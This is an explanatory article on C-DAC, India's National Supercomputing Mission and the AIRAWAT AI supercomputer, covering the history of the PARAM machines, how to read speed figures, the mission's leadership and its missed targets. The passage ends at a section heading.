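# C-DAC, the AIRAWAT supercomputer and the leadership of India's National Supercomputing Mission

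## C-DAC and Indian supercomputing before AIRAWAT, 1987 to 2019

The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) is an Indian government research body based in Pune that designs and installs most of the country's public research supercomputers. A supercomputer links hundreds or thousands of processors to work on one calculation, such as a weather forecast or a protein simulation. C-DAC is one of two institutions running the National Supercomputing Mission (NSM), the government programme that has put these machines into Indian universities and laboratories since 2015. C-DAC also houses AIRAWAT, the government's AI computing platform.

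C-DAC is legally an autonomous scientific society under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), with its own memorandum of association, rather than a department of the ministry. But the ministry fills its top post, according to the Director General's message on C-DAC's *Thematic Area* page.

Besides its supercomputing work, C-DAC develops processors, hospital software, cyber-security tools and software for Indian languages, and it trains more than 5,000 students a year. Much of this breadth came from a 2003 merger in which C-DAC absorbed three other state electronics and software bodies. It had about 3,000 staff in 2011, according to Sakaal Times' *Cyber security top priority* (2011). In *National Supercomputing Mission* (2025), Kuvelkar, one of its senior scientists, counted 12 C-DAC locations.

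### The refused Cray and PARAM 8000

In the 1980s India tried to buy an American supercomputer, a Cray X-MP, for weather forecasting. The United States refused in 1987 because the machine could also be used for weapons research. According to *Diffused goals*, a 2015 opinion column in Deccan Herald, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi then approved an agency to build a supercomputer in India, at the urging of his scientific advisers. The agency began in November 1987 as the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing Technology and took its present name in March 1988. C-DAC's *About Us* page gives 1988 as the founding year and the American refusal as the reason. Some accounts also date the refusal to 1988, which seems inconsistent with the agency already existing in 1987.

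The government gave the new centre three years and, depending on the account, Rs 30 crore or Rs 37.5 crore (a crore is ten million) to build a machine capable of a billion arithmetic operations a second by 1991. The lower figure was roughly the price of the Cray. A Cray of that period relied on a few very fast processors, which India could not buy. C-DAC's engineers reached their goal by using a large number of cheap transputers instead. These were British chips with built-in links for passing messages to their neighbours. Each chip had its own memory and worked on its own piece of the problem.

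C-DAC delivered a 64-processor PARAM 8000 in August 1991. A 256-processor version had a theoretical speed of one billion operations a second, though on real work it sustained only 100 to 200 million. The design sold abroad, including in Russia and Germany. The popular claim that the prototype ranked second in the world in 1990 comes from a 1998 magazine article about a show in Zurich, and the comparison covered only the machines that ran there.

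Later PARAM machines used the same parallel approach with faster commercial processors. PARAM Padma reached about a trillion operations a second in 2002, and PARAM Yuva II about 500 trillion in 2013.

### How to read a supercomputer's speed

Like PARAM 8000, every later machine had a gap between its theoretical and sustained speeds, and it is not always clear which of the two an official figure refers to. Speed is measured in flops, the number of additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part that a machine performs per second. A teraflop is 10^12 flops, a petaflop (PF) is 10^15 and an exaflop is 10^18.

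Rpeak is the theoretical maximum, calculated from a machine's specifications. In *Exa-scale Vision of India*, C-DAC's former head, Darbari (2021), described a C-DAC-designed server with two 24-core processors running at 2.4 billion cycles a second. Each core can complete up to 32 operations per cycle, so the peak is 48 × 2.4 × 10^9 × 32, or about 3.7 teraflops.

Rmax is the speed a computer reaches on a standard test. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers, uses the LINPACK benchmark, in which the computer solves a very large system of linear equations. Solving n equations takes roughly 2n³/3 operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives Rmax. Darbari's server reached 68% of its peak speed. When C-DAC linked four such servers, the figure fell to 64%, because processors do no calculating while they wait for data from one another. PARAM Yuva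 II reached 361 of its 524 teraflops, or 69%.

Precision matters even more for AI machines. The TOP500 counts double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64 bits per number and keeps about 16 significant digits. Simulations of weather or molecules often need this precision because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers, often of 16 bits, and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, process those far faster. Indian officials therefore often quote a second figure, in "AI petaflops". The Department of Science and Technology lists one machine, at the government's National Informatics Centre in Delhi, at both 1.3 PF and 50 AI PF, a 38-fold difference for the same hardware. AI petaflops are a poor guide to how fast a machine can run climate simulations, and they can't meaningfully be added to double-precision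 totals.

### The design of the National Supercomputing Mission

In January 2012, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a much larger programme. A dispute over who should run it took up part of the next three years. According to the Deccan Herald columnist, the government passed over C-DAC, which already had a blueprint, and picked the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, a university whose computing centre mostly used supercomputers and did little to develop them. A compromise in 2013 brought in both institutions and the two government departments behind them, which probably explains why the mission has two of each.

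The cabinet's economic committee approved the NSM on 25 March 2015, according to Business Standard's *Cabinet approves Rs.4,500 crore National Supercomputing Mission*. A ministerial answer that July, in the Lok Sabha's *National Super Computing Mission* (2015), gives the date as 27 March. The mission officially started in April, according to *National Supercomputing Mission Powers India's Research Ecosystem with 37 Systems, 40 Petaflops* (2025), a release from PIB, the government's press office. The budget was Rs 4,500 crore, then about $730 million, over seven years.

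The Department of Science and Technology (DST) and the electronics department that became MeitY in 2016 jointly steer the mission, and C-DAC and IISc implement it. The Ministry of Earth Sciences' *High Performance Computing* (2016), a reply to parliament, lists funding of Rs 2,740 crore from DST and Rs 1,760 crore from the electronics department. DST, which C-DAC does not answer to, was therefore to provide about three fifths of the money. A technical advisory committee under V. K. Saraswat, a member of the government's policy body NITI Aayog, guided the work, with expert groups for infrastructure, research, applications and training.

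The mission promised a grid of more than 70 computing facilities, which researchers would reach over the National Knowledge Network, the government's high-speed link between universities and laboratories. According to the Department of Science and Technology, the original target was a total of 15 to 20 PF by 2022. Three of the machines were to have at least 3 PF each, and the rest would range from a few teraflops to several hundred. The government later raised the total to 45 PF at the same cost. That is at most three times the original target, though the department describes it as a sixfold jump. The deadline was also extended, to 31 December 2025 according to Digital India.

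The Deccan Herald column attacked the plan within months of its approval. An official roadmap of 2013 had set out to develop petascale machines in India as a step towards an exaflop. The columnist argued that the approved mission had drifted from building supercomputers to using them, and that a grid made up entirely of imported systems would leave India exposed to the kind of refusal that had led to C-DAC's creation. The rules gave the argument some support. In July 2015 the minister told parliament that the implementing agencies could import whatever India did not make, including processors, memory, motherboards, network switches and software, which together account for almost everything in a supercomputer except its assembly.

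### From buying to building: PARAM Shivay

The mission responded with a revised plan, which officials call "buy to build", to raise the Indian share in stages. According to *National Supercomputing Mission (NSM) & High-Performance Computing in India* (2025), from the Delhi policy institute IMPRI, the first phase would install six machines made mostly of imported components, with 30% Indian input, and set up an assembly line. The second phase aimed at 50%, and in the third, Indian engineers would develop both hardware and software. Other accounts put the Indian share in the first phase at 60%. Such percentages depend heavily on whether one counts parts, cost or labour, so neither first-phase figure is a good measure of independence from foreign suppliers.

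Progress was slow at first. In August 2016, well over a year after the approval, the government was still inviting companies to express interest in becoming technology partners. It had released Rs 120 crore, less than 3% of the budget, to C-DAC and IISc for preparatory work. The six first-phase machines were due in 2017, according to India Science and Technology's *Major Achievements*.

PARAM Shivay, at the Indian Institute of Technology (BHU) in Varanasi, was the first supercomputer that the mission assembled in India. Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated it on 19 February 2019. It cost Rs 32.5 crore and has a peak performance of 838 teraflops. It has 192 nodes (individual computers) with ordinary processors, 20 with extra memory and only 11 with GPUs, so it was built for simulation, with AI at most a secondary use.

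"Indigenously assembled" is an accurate and modest label. The achievement was putting a working system together in India, and importing processors and boards was still permitted. Design came next, and in 2019 C-DAC had early versions of its own server, Rudra, and network, Trinetra, but these reached researchers' machines only in the following decade.

By DST's commissioning dates, the mission had three machines at the end of 2019: PARAM Shivay and two small systems at C-DAC in Pune, totalling about 1.1 PF. Two larger machines, at Kharagpur and Pune, were also in place or nearly so, but DST lists them under 2020. Even counting those two, the mission had delivered less than a third of its original minimum target after more than half of its seven years.

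### Many mid-sized machines

The same money could have bought one very large computer. In his 2025 talk, Kuvelkar gave C-DAC's two reasons for not doing that. Machines at many sites reach a wider community of scientists, and a single giant one would need more electricity than one location could easily supply. The first reason is quite strong for a country that was also trying to train people to use supercomputers, because a machine on campus comes with local staff and courses.

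Dividing computing power among many machines puts researchers at a disadvantage when their problem is too big for any one of them, because seventy networked computers cannot work as one computer seventy times as fast. In a weather model, for example, each processor handles a patch of the atmosphere and must swap values with its neighbours at every time step, thousands of times in a run. Inside a single machine, a specialised network does this in millionths of a second. Between cities the delay is thousands of times longer, and the processors would spend nearly all their time waiting. The National Knowledge Network lets a scientist in Assam log in to a computer in Pune, but it cannot make computers in the two places work as a single machine for a job like this.

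The original targets left little room for very large simulations. Three machines of 3 PF would take up 9 PF of the planned 15 to 20, leaving at most 11 PF for nearly 70 other sites, or around 160 teraflops each. A user with a very large simulation could hope for 3 PF or slightly more, and only with sole use of a machine.

How much that matters depends on the problem. Darbari estimated that simulating a million atoms for one microsecond would take three months on a 100-teraflop machine and about 15 days at exascale. That is a large difference for someone waiting on a drug study, but the exascale machine is nominally 10,000 times as fast and finishes only six times sooner. If his figures are right, a single run of this kind cannot use most of a giant computer. Many mid-sized machines therefore seem a reasonable choice for molecular simulation, but a worse one for problems that keep running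 faster as processors are added.

Rather than wait for the mission, the weather agencies bought their own machines from their own budget under the Ministry of Earth Sciences, so India's fastest computers at the end of the decade were outside the NSM. India had eleven systems in the TOP500 in 2015 and two in November 2019, both imported Crays at weather institutes in Pune and Noida. PARAM Shivay was too small to make the list.

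### C-DAC's heads up to 2021

Vijay Bhatkar, an electrical engineer, was C-DAC's founding director. He led the work on PARAM 8000 and still headed the series when PARAM 10000 appeared in 1998. R. K. Arora, S. Ramakrishnan and Rajan T. Joseph followed him. Rajat Moona then took over as Director General on 1 June 2011, as Sakaal Times reported that week.

Hemant Darbari had been with C-DAC from its founding. Indian Bureaucracy's undated notice *Hemant Darbari appointed DG* records his appointment as Director General on a five-year contract. The appointment must have come after 28 March 2017, when he attended a software launch as Executive Director (*28 March 2017*, 2017). He was Director General by the spring of 2019, when Business Standard's *C-DAC announces Tech Conclave 2019* quoted him under that title, and he still held the post in a 2021 conference profile, the Russian Quantum Center's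 *Hemant Darbari* (2021). By 3 December 2021 he was introducing himself as the former Director General. A five-year contract that began after March 2017 would have run into 2022, so he appears to have left before it ended.

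## AIRAWAT from proposal to working machine, 2020 to 2026

Planners designed the National Supercomputing Mission for scientific simulation, and NITI Aayog wanted a separate national computer for AI. It first suggested one in its June 2018 AI strategy, according to Analytics India Magazine, and then requested Rs 7,500 crore. That sum also covered 25 new research centres, OpenGov Asia reported, so it does not show what the computer alone would have cost.

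### The 2020 proposal

A detailed plan followed in January 2020, in NITI Aayog's *AIRAWAT* (2020). The name is short for AI Research, Analytics and Knowledge Assimilation Platform. NITI Aayog argued that India's existing supercomputers could not do the job, because they had been bought for particular purposes such as weather modelling, they were already running at full capacity, and most start-ups had no access to them. Training a neural network also needs different storage from running a simulation, because training repeatedly reads the same large dataset in random order, while a simulation mostly writes out results.

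The planners chose one large central facility, whereas the NSM's approach was to put mid-sized machines on many campuses. One alternative was commercial cloud services, but NITI Aayog worried about data sharing and the unpredictable cost of moving data. Another was a set of small AI machines, which would have meant paying for buildings and staff at every site. A central facility was probably the right choice for AI, because training a large model, like running a weather model, needs many processors in one place. People who need only a few GPUs lose little, as long as they can log in from anywhere.

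The plan called for more than 100 AI petaflops, which users would access as a cloud service over the National Knowledge Network. An inter-ministerial task force would be in charge, a leading academic institution would house the machine, and a company chosen by open tender would build and maintain it. The project was to take six months once the money was approved. NITI Aayog gave no cost estimate and left the price to be set by bidding.

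NITI Aayog expected such a machine to put India on a par with Europe and Japan, but the appendix to its plan suggests otherwise. Japan's AI computer ABCI, in service since 2018, was rated at 550 petaflops at low precision, more than five times the Indian target. Its owners had raised $172 million for the machine, a prototype and a new data centre. NITI Aayog also expected AIRAWAT to exceed India's 20 fastest supercomputers combined, but this seems to compare AI petaflops with double-precision ones.

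### PARAM Siddhi-AI, the first half

India's first large public AI machine, PARAM Siddhi-AI, came from the NSM, which NITI Aayog had criticised for having no focus on AI. C-DAC installed it in Pune in 2020. According to the NSM's *PARAM Siddhi-AI* page, it has 42 DGX A100 nodes, which are ready-made servers from the American chip designer NVIDIA. Each node has eight A100 GPUs and two AMD CPUs. The mission rates the machine at 210 AI petaflops, about twice what NITI Aayog had asked for in January 2020.

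The mission seems to have treated PARAM Siddhi-AI as an answer to that request. The mission's description of the machine repeats parts of the AIRAWAT plan almost word for word, including the argument for a centralised facility and the list of uses, from precision diagnostics to crop infestations.

The French company Bull supplied the hardware. domain-b's *India’s Param Siddhi-AI is 63rd among world’s top 500 supercomputers* describes the design as NVIDIA's standard plan for linking DGX servers, with C-DAC's own software on top. The headline rank is from November 2020. TOP500's *Center for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC)* page now gives 62nd, still the best position any C-DAC machine has reached.

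### How big AIRAWAT is

MeitY paid for AIRAWAT under a separate scheme, the National Program on AI, and gave the work to C-DAC, so the academic host in the original plan no longer had a role. The ministry called it a proof of concept, a smaller first version to show that the idea works. C-DAC joined the new nodes to the older PARAM Siddhi-AI and entered the combined computer in the TOP500 in May 2023 as AIRAWAT-PSAI, where "PSAI" evidently stands for PARAM Siddhi-AI.

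The listed manufacturer is Netweb Technologies, an Indian maker of high-end computers that also supplied PARAM Yuva II in 2013. But the nodes are again DGX A100s, which NVIDIA designs and sells as finished servers, so Netweb's role was probably to supply, connect and install them. In February 2026, Netweb launched its own AI systems, built around newer NVIDIA chips, under the government's "Make in India" label, according to Lokmat Times' *Netweb launches 'Make in India' AI supercomputing systems* (2026).

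The TOP500 entry does not give the number of nodes, but it can be calculated from the core count. The list counts each of an A100's 108 processing units as a core. A DGX A100 node has 128 CPU cores and eight GPUs, so it counts as 128 + 8 × 108, or 992 cores. AIRAWAT-PSAI has 81,344 cores, which is exactly 82 nodes and therefore 656 GPUs. PARAM Siddhi-AI has 41,664 cores, which is exactly 42 nodes. That leaves 40 nodes for the part that MeitY added.

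Other figures support this inference. The National Supercomputing Mission also gives 82 nodes and 656 GPUs for the combined system. NVIDIA rates a DGX A100 at 5 AI petaflops, so 40 of them provide the 200 AI petaflops that MeitY advertised. NVIDIA specifies 19.5 trillion double-precision operations a second for an A100, so a node's eight GPUs can do 156 trillion, and its two AMD processors add about 4.6 trillion. Across 82 nodes, that comes to 13.17 PF, which matches the theoretical peak (Rpeak) in the TOP500 entry.

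The published peaks for PARAM Siddhi-AI alone conflict. The mission gives 6.745 PF, while TOP500's *PARAM Siddhi-AI* entry lists 5.27 PF. The mission's figure is again based on 19.5 teraflops per GPU. TOP500's works out to 15.1 teraflops per GPU, roughly what an A100 can do at its base clock speed instead of its maximum. The two figures therefore most likely describe the same hardware, and the higher one should be compared with AIRAWAT's 13.17 PF.

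### Four speeds for one machine

Press reports and official documents have given AIRAWAT's speed as 8.5, 13.17, 200 and 790 petaflops, among other figures. Abhishek Singh, then an additional secretary at MeitY, gave most of these figures in a May 2023 statement that appears in Governance Now's *India's ‘AIRAWAT’ ranks 75th in top 500 Supercomputing List* (2023).

| Figure | What it measures | Hardware it covers |
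|---|---|---|
| 8.5 PF | Double precision, achieved on the benchmark (Rmax) | All 82 nodes |
| 13.17 PF | Double precision, theoretical (Rpeak) | All 82 nodes |
| 200 AI PF | Low precision, theoretical | The 40 nodes added for AIRAWAT |
| 210 AI PF | Low precision, theoretical | The 42 nodes of PARAM Siddhi-AI |
| 410 AI PF | Low precision, theoretical | All 82 nodes |
| 790 AI PF | Low precision, theoretical | A planned ceiling, not installed |

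The 8.5 PF is the only measured speed among them. According to TOP500, C-DAC's engineers had the machine solve a system of about 1.6 million equations, which takes a little over five minutes at 8.5 PF. That speed is 65% of the theoretical peak, a normal share for a machine of this kind. PARAM Siddhi-AI had reached 4.62 PF, so nearly doubling the number of nodes made the computer 1.84 times as fast.

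The AI figures overstate the hardware's performance more than the double-precision figures do. NVIDIA's figure of 5 petaflops per node assumes 624 teraflops per GPU, a rate that applies only when half of a neural network's weights are zero, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. For an ordinary network, the specified rate is 312 teraflops per GPU, which reduces the combined machine's total from 410 AI petaflops to about 205. Real programs reach only part of that.

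By a rough estimate, AIRAWAT could train a small language model from scratch in about 12 days if no other jobs ran on it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training text, so a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would need 8.4 × 10^22 operations. The estimate assumes that all 656 GPUs run at 40% of their ordinary speed.

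### The fall from 75th place

AIRAWAT-PSAI entered the TOP500 at 75th and has fallen on every list since. It ranked 89th in November 2023, 110th in June 2024, 136th in November 2024, 162nd in June 2025 and 188th in November 2025. In June 2026 it was 211th, with the same number of cores and the same speed as three years earlier, according to TOP500 (2026).

AIRAWAT did not get slower, but it lost a place each time another owner installed a faster machine. Xinhua reported in *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) that the November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the lowest turnover in its history. AIRAWAT therefore cannot have dropped far. A much faster Indian machine slipped three places on that list, and TOP500 shows that a slower one, C-DAC's PARAM Rudra-103, slipped 23. If AIRAWAT's speed did not change, its rank should be between 214th and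 234th.

For users, the age of the chips matters more than the machine's rank. The A100 dates from 2020, and each one has 40 gigabytes of memory. A 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers takes up 14 gigabytes and fits easily on one GPU, while a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and needs at least four GPUs. Training either model requires additional memory.

### The official claims of 2023

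The government falsely claimed in its announcement that AIRAWAT's 75th place on the TOP500 "puts India on top of AI Supercomputing nations worldwide", and its AI portal, IndiaAI (2023), also published the claim. The TOP500 ranks individual computers by their speed in double-precision arithmetic. It doesn't rank nations or measure AI capacity, and 74 computers on it were faster than AIRAWAT.

Some of the faster machines used the same type of chip. In November 2023, TOP500 (2023) ranked NVIDIA-based machines in the United States, Japan and Australia above AIRAWAT, including one owned by NVIDIA. ABCI, which NITI Aayog had presented as a model, had reached 19.9 PF on the benchmark in 2019, more than twice AIRAWAT's speed four years later. It also had more AI petaflops, 550 to AIRAWAT's 410. C-DAC's own PARAM Siddhi-AI had ranked higher in 2020 than AIRAWAT's 75th place. Yet a PIB background note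 repeated the claim in April 2025, by which time AIRAWAT was 136th.

C-DAC's Director General, E. Magesh, claimed more modestly that AIRAWAT was the fastest supercomputer in the country. This was correct for machines in the TOP500, which covers only those whose owners submit results. NDTV's *India’s AIRAWAT Is 75th Fastest Supercomputer In The World* (2023) reported that the other three Indian entries on the 2023 list ranked 131st, 169th and 316th. One of them, PARAM Siddhi-AI, kept its own entry until June 2024 although its 42 nodes were already part of AIRAWAT-PSAI, so a total of India's listed computing power in that period would count those nodes twice.

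AIRAWAT still led in November 2024, when a minister's reply in the Lok Sabha listed it first of six Indian systems. The next fastest were two weather computers at 5.94 PF each. One of them, Arka at the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology in Pune, later reached 8.28 PF according to TOP500, less than 3% below AIRAWAT.

AIRAWAT lost its lead to a private company, the Mumbai firm Yotta. According to TOP500's *Shakti Cloud, Yotta Data Services Private Limited* page, Yotta entered the list at 28th in November 2025 with a machine of 84.31 PF, about ten times AIRAWAT's speed. The machine uses NVIDIA's H100, the chip that followed the A100. Magesh's claim has been out of date since at least November 2025. In June 2026 AIRAWAT was still the fastest of C-DAC's machines on the TOP500 list, ahead of the new PARAM Rudra-104 in Bengaluru at 7.03 PF.

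### Users and the missing expansion

Officials have said much more about AIRAWAT's intended users than about its actual ones. Digital India's *POC for AI Research Analytics and Knowledge Dissemination (AIRAWAT)* page lists the government's technology innovation hubs, research laboratories, industry, start-ups and any institution on the National Knowledge Network. In the statements Governance Now collected in May 2023, Magesh said that C-DAC had begun to sign up start-ups and small firms working on AI. Another MeitY official, Sunita Verma, expected the machine to help BHASHINI, the government's programme for translating between Indian languages. A third, Bhuvnesh Kumar, wanted C-DAC to offer access "at a nominal cost".

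None of these accounts names a model trained on AIRAWAT or a company that used it. The NSM's published totals for researchers and papers combine dozens of machines, so they don't show how AIRAWAT was used either. Its 656 GPUs probably didn't stand idle, since India was short of GPUs and the PARAM Siddhi-AI half had been open to researchers since 2020. But a central AI facility was meant to help people whom the older supercomputers had shut out, especially start-ups, and the official descriptions offer no evidence on whether it did.

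AIRAWAT's planned expansion almost certainly did not happen. In 2023 MeitY had a roadmap for expanding it to 1,000 AI petaflops. Two years later PIB gave a lower ceiling of 790 and still wrote that the proof of concept "will be developed", although that system had been in the TOP500 since 2023. The unchanged TOP500 entry in June 2026 is limited evidence, since an expanded machine keeps its old figures until its owner submits a new test. But C-DAC had every reason to submit one, because AIRAWAT's rank was falling twice a year.

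Reaching 790 AI petaflops would take 158 nodes of the 2020 type, at 5 AI petaflops each, or 76 more than C-DAC has. That is a fairly small order by commercial AI standards, and newer chips would have reduced the number of nodes. From March 2024, however, the government had another route to AI computing power, the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises access to GPUs.

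## The National Supercomputing Mission under E. Magesh, 2021 to 2026

While C-DAC was assembling AIRAWAT from NVIDIA's ready-made servers, it was also designing its own servers for the National Supercomputing Mission. Magesh Ethirajan, usually called E. Magesh, has headed C-DAC for most of that work. A. K. Nath, a retired colonel, was Director General after Hemant Darbari and before Magesh. Nath held the post when the governor of West Bengal inaugurated a supercomputer at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur on 27 March 2022, according to India Education Diary's *Petascale Supercomputer Param Shakti inaugurated at IIT Kharagpur under National Supercomputing Mission*. Magesh held it by May 2023, when he commented on AIRAWAT's ranking, so he took over in the preceding 14 months.

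In a message on C-DAC's website, Magesh thanks MeitY for assigning him the role but gives no date or length of term. The site still listed him as Director General in October 2026. According to a short profile from EICTA, a training academy for electronics and computing, he has more than 30 years of experience in design engineering, project management and turnkey projects, in which a contractor hands over a complete working system.

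For a time Magesh also ran the Centre for Materials for Electronics Technology (C-MET), another MeitY body in Pune. C-MET's staff page lists him as Director General with "additional charge", the civil-service term for holding a second post alongside one's own. He appears to have since left that post. Chemindigest's *Dr. R. Ratheesh Takes Charge as Director General of C-MET* reports that the cabinet's appointments committee has approved Ratheesh, previously the head of C-MET's Hyderabad centre, for the job.

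### Magesh's case for Indian processors

Chowdhary (2025) interviewed Magesh for the Financial Express that December in *Our processors support the Atmanirbhar Bharat vision*. "Atmanirbhar Bharat", or self-reliant India, is the government's slogan for making more in India. Magesh discussed quantum computers working alongside conventional ones and running AI close to where data originates, such as in electricity grids. He called RISC-V "open, customisable and ideal for sovereign computing".

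RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can carry out. Intel and AMD control the instruction set their chips use, and the British firm Arm charges for its own. Anyone may design a RISC-V chip without permission, so no foreign owner can withdraw it from India. This matters to C-DAC, which India set up because it had been refused a Cray supercomputer. Someone still has to design a fast chip around the instruction set and find a factory to make it.

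C-DAC is still far from producing a RISC-V chip for supercomputers. In the same month as the interview, according to its list of press coverage, it unveiled DHRUV64, a two-core, 1 GHz processor for industrial and defence equipment. The Intel processors in one of its recent supercomputers each have 24 cores running at 2.4 GHz. Multiplying cores by clock speed gives a 29-fold difference, and the Intel chip also does more arithmetic per cycle.

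On 3 January 2026 Magesh spoke at the opening of a supercomputing facility at IIT Madras, in Chennai. He described how C-DAC had developed its servers and urged researchers to adopt Indian systems, according to IIT Madras' *MeitY Secretary Shri S. Krishnan launches ‘Param Shakti’ Supercomputing facility* (2026). The appeal makes sense because the mission can pay for the first few Indian machines on a campus, but the manufacturers need customers who will buy them with their own money.

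In an undated article for the magazine eGov, Magesh argued that public bodies need AI they can run reliably themselves, and he listed "sovereign models" among C-DAC's priorities. He wrote that AIRAWAT had more than 1,400 users, including over 100 start-ups, from more than 250 organisations. These figures don't measure how much computing time the start-ups received. Magesh put AIRAWAT's speed at 538 AI petaflops, above the 410 of its known hardware. He gave no breakdown, but if the difference is new equipment, C-DAC has carried out about a third of the planned expansion to 790.

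### What is Indian in a PARAM Rudra

C-DAC designs the Rudra server, its main product under the mission, and two Indian contract manufacturers, VVDN Technologies and Kaynes Technologies, build it. The processors and accelerators come from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, according to the science minister's statement to parliament in the Department of Science and Technology's *Indigenous Initiatives for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Specific Supercomputers* (2025). Supercomputers that use these servers are called PARAM Rudra.

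The small PARAM Rudra supercomputer at C-DAC's Delhi centre uses foreign chips for all its arithmetic and a foreign network to move data between nodes. According to the National Supercomputing Mission's *PARAM Rudra C-DAC, Delhi*, it has 38 computing nodes, each with two Intel Xeon processors. Two of the nodes also have NVIDIA A100 GPUs and provide about a third of the machine's 200 teraflops. The main network is InfiniBand from Mellanox, which NVIDIA owns.

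C-DAC has developed its own network, Trinetra, to replace InfiniBand. A first version proved the concept. According to PIB's background paper of April 2025, C-DAC then tested Trinetra-A, which runs at 100 gigabits a second, in a 1-petaflop PARAM Rudra in Pune. It planned the 200-gigabit Trinetra-B for a much larger machine in Bengaluru. Reaching 200 gigabits would be a considerable achievement for a home-designed network, but PARAM Siddhi-AI already had InfiniBand of that speed in 2020.

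The other Indian parts are a liquid cooling system and the system software. Direct-to-chip cooling sends liquid through plates on the hottest chips, because liquid carries heat away better than air. C-DAC's software stack runs on AlmaLinux, a free version of the Linux operating system. The Delhi machine's AI tools include NVIDIA's cuDNN library and Google's TensorFlow, so AI users also depend on American software.

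The processor is the hardest part to replace. C-DAC has planned a supercomputer processor, AUM, but its status is unclear. *Supercomputers in India*, from the exam-preparation site Ensure IAS, lists AUM among the mission's processors, but it also lists Rudra, which is a server. In December 2025 the science minister did not mention AUM and told parliament only that the government was contemplating an Indian processor, with industry partners, for the mission's second phase. In January 2025 C-DAC had strengthened a partnership with the American firmware company AMI to develop servers around Intel chips, so the next Rudra generation will probably depend on imports too.

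Official figures for Indian content are still hard to interpret. PIB's paper gives 40% Indian "value addition" for the mission's second phase but does not define the term. If it means a share of a machine's value, expensive NVIDIA chips would lower the figure even if Indian workers had assembled every board. PIB describes the third phase's goal as "complete indigenization", again without giving a formula.

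In November 2024 a junior minister told the Lok Sabha that three PARAM Rudra machines had been "designed, developed and manufactured entirely within the country". This is wrong if it includes the chips. Digital India's *37 supercomputers with a total computing power of 40 Petaflops deployed* makes a more defensible claim, in which self-reliance means making critical sub-components in India. C-DAC can now design and repair its own servers and switch between chip suppliers, but it could not keep building servers if the United States stopped selling India the chips.

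### From 13 machines to 40

The science minister's answer of December 2025 lists every NSM machine with its speed and year of commissioning. Adding up the speeds by year gives a consistent series, and IANS's *India’s supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026) adds the government's total for September 2026. The speeds are mostly theoretical peaks.

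| End of | Systems | Combined speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 | 14.8 PF |
| 2021 | 17 | 17.6 PF |
| 2022 | 28 | 26.1 PF |
| 2023 | 29 | 27.1 PF |
| 2024 | 34 | 33.5 PF |
| 2025 | 37 | 40.3 PF |
| September 2026 | 40 | 68 PF |

The mission recovered quickly from its slow start. By the end of 2021 it had reached its original 2022 target of 15 to 20 PF, though PARAM Siddhi-AI alone supplied more than a third of the total. It fell far short of the more than 70 facilities planned in 2015. At the end of 2025 it had machines at C-DAC and only 23 other institutions. Of its 37 machines, 24 run below 1 PF, and those 24 together total less than 10 PF.

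Growth nearly stopped in 2023, when the only new machine was a 1 PF PARAM Rudra pilot, probably largely because C-DAC was moving from foreign servers to its own. In September 2024 Prime Minister Modi inaugurated three PARAM Rudra machines. A 1 PF system near Pune serves radio astronomers, a 3 PF system in Delhi serves materials science and atomic physics, and an 838-teraflop system in Kolkata serves physics, cosmology and earth sciences. Systems at IIT Bombay, IIT Madras and IIT Patna followed in 2025. The IIT Madras facility is called Param Shakti, like the older machine at Kharagpur.

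The increase from 40 to 68 PF in 2026 almost certainly came from three machines. In January, ThePrint's *Supercomputer Param Shakti’s server has been designed in India* (2026) listed three systems under construction: 20 PF at C-DAC in Bengaluru, 6 PF at IIT Delhi and 838 teraflops at IIT Jammu. Their combined 26.8 PF would bring the total to 67.1 PF and the number of systems to 40. No official list of the 40 systems confirms that these three account for the increase.

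It also helps to settle the size of the Bengaluru machine. The science minister gave 20 PF, but two headlines dated 15 October 2025 in C-DAC's press list give 30 and 35 PF. If either of the larger figures were right, the national total would be at least 77 PF. They may refer to a bigger plan or reflect a different way of counting.

The Bengaluru machine's speed in practice is less clear. PARAM Rudra-104, the Bengaluru entry on the June 2026 TOP500 list, reached only 7.03 PF. The entry probably covers only part of the machine, because a complete 20 PF machine with AIRAWAT's efficiency would reach about 13 PF and would be C-DAC's fastest.

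The IIT Delhi system is almost certainly PARAM Pragya. Modi inaugurated it at the institute's Sonipat campus on 8 August 2026, according to the news agency ANI's report *PM Modi Opens Param Pragya AI Facility at IIT Delhi* (2026), which does not give the machine's speed. In the opinion piece *Param pragya*, Subramanian (2026) places the machine under the NSM and names C-DAC as a partner, which fits ThePrint's description.

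### Missed dates and the official explanation

By 2021 the mission had a clear plan for its third phase, which, according to IAS Gyan, another exam-preparation site, would raise total capacity to about 45 PF with three 3 PF machines and a 20 PF national facility. C-DAC eventually built all four. The three smaller machines arrived in 2024 and 2025, and the large one in 2026, after the mission's extended deadline of 31 December 2025. On that date the total was about 5 PF short of the target.

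More ambitious forecasts missed by wider margins. PIB's April 2025 paper forecast that 45 PF would be added to the existing 35 PF in 2024-25, although that financial year had already ended. The mission added only about 5 PF in the rest of 2025. It also missed a reported target of 90 PF by March 2026, as the total six months later was 68 PF. In December 2025 the science minister told parliament that C-DAC was commissioning ten more machines, but the number of machines had risen by only three by September 2026.

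The government has given parliament no reason for the delays. In November 2024 Vamsi Krishna Gaddam, a member of the Lok Sabha, asked whether the mission would meet its 2024 deadline "despite previous extensions" and, if not, why. The minister replied that the mission now ran until December 2025, then described its achievements.

A shortage of approved money was not the main cause. The government had spent Rs 1,218 crore, or 27% of the budget, by December 2023, according to Rediff's *Govt Spends Rs 1,218 Cr on Supercomputing Mission*. The original seven years had ended more than a year earlier. PIB's figure for April 2025 was Rs 1,874 crore "allocated / utilized", or 42%. In December 2025, the news site India Strategic reported that the mission had used its entire Rs 4,500 crore. That would mean spending about Rs 2,600 crore more in eight months, which is hard to believe even including the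 cost of the Bengaluru machine.

### Users, papers and training

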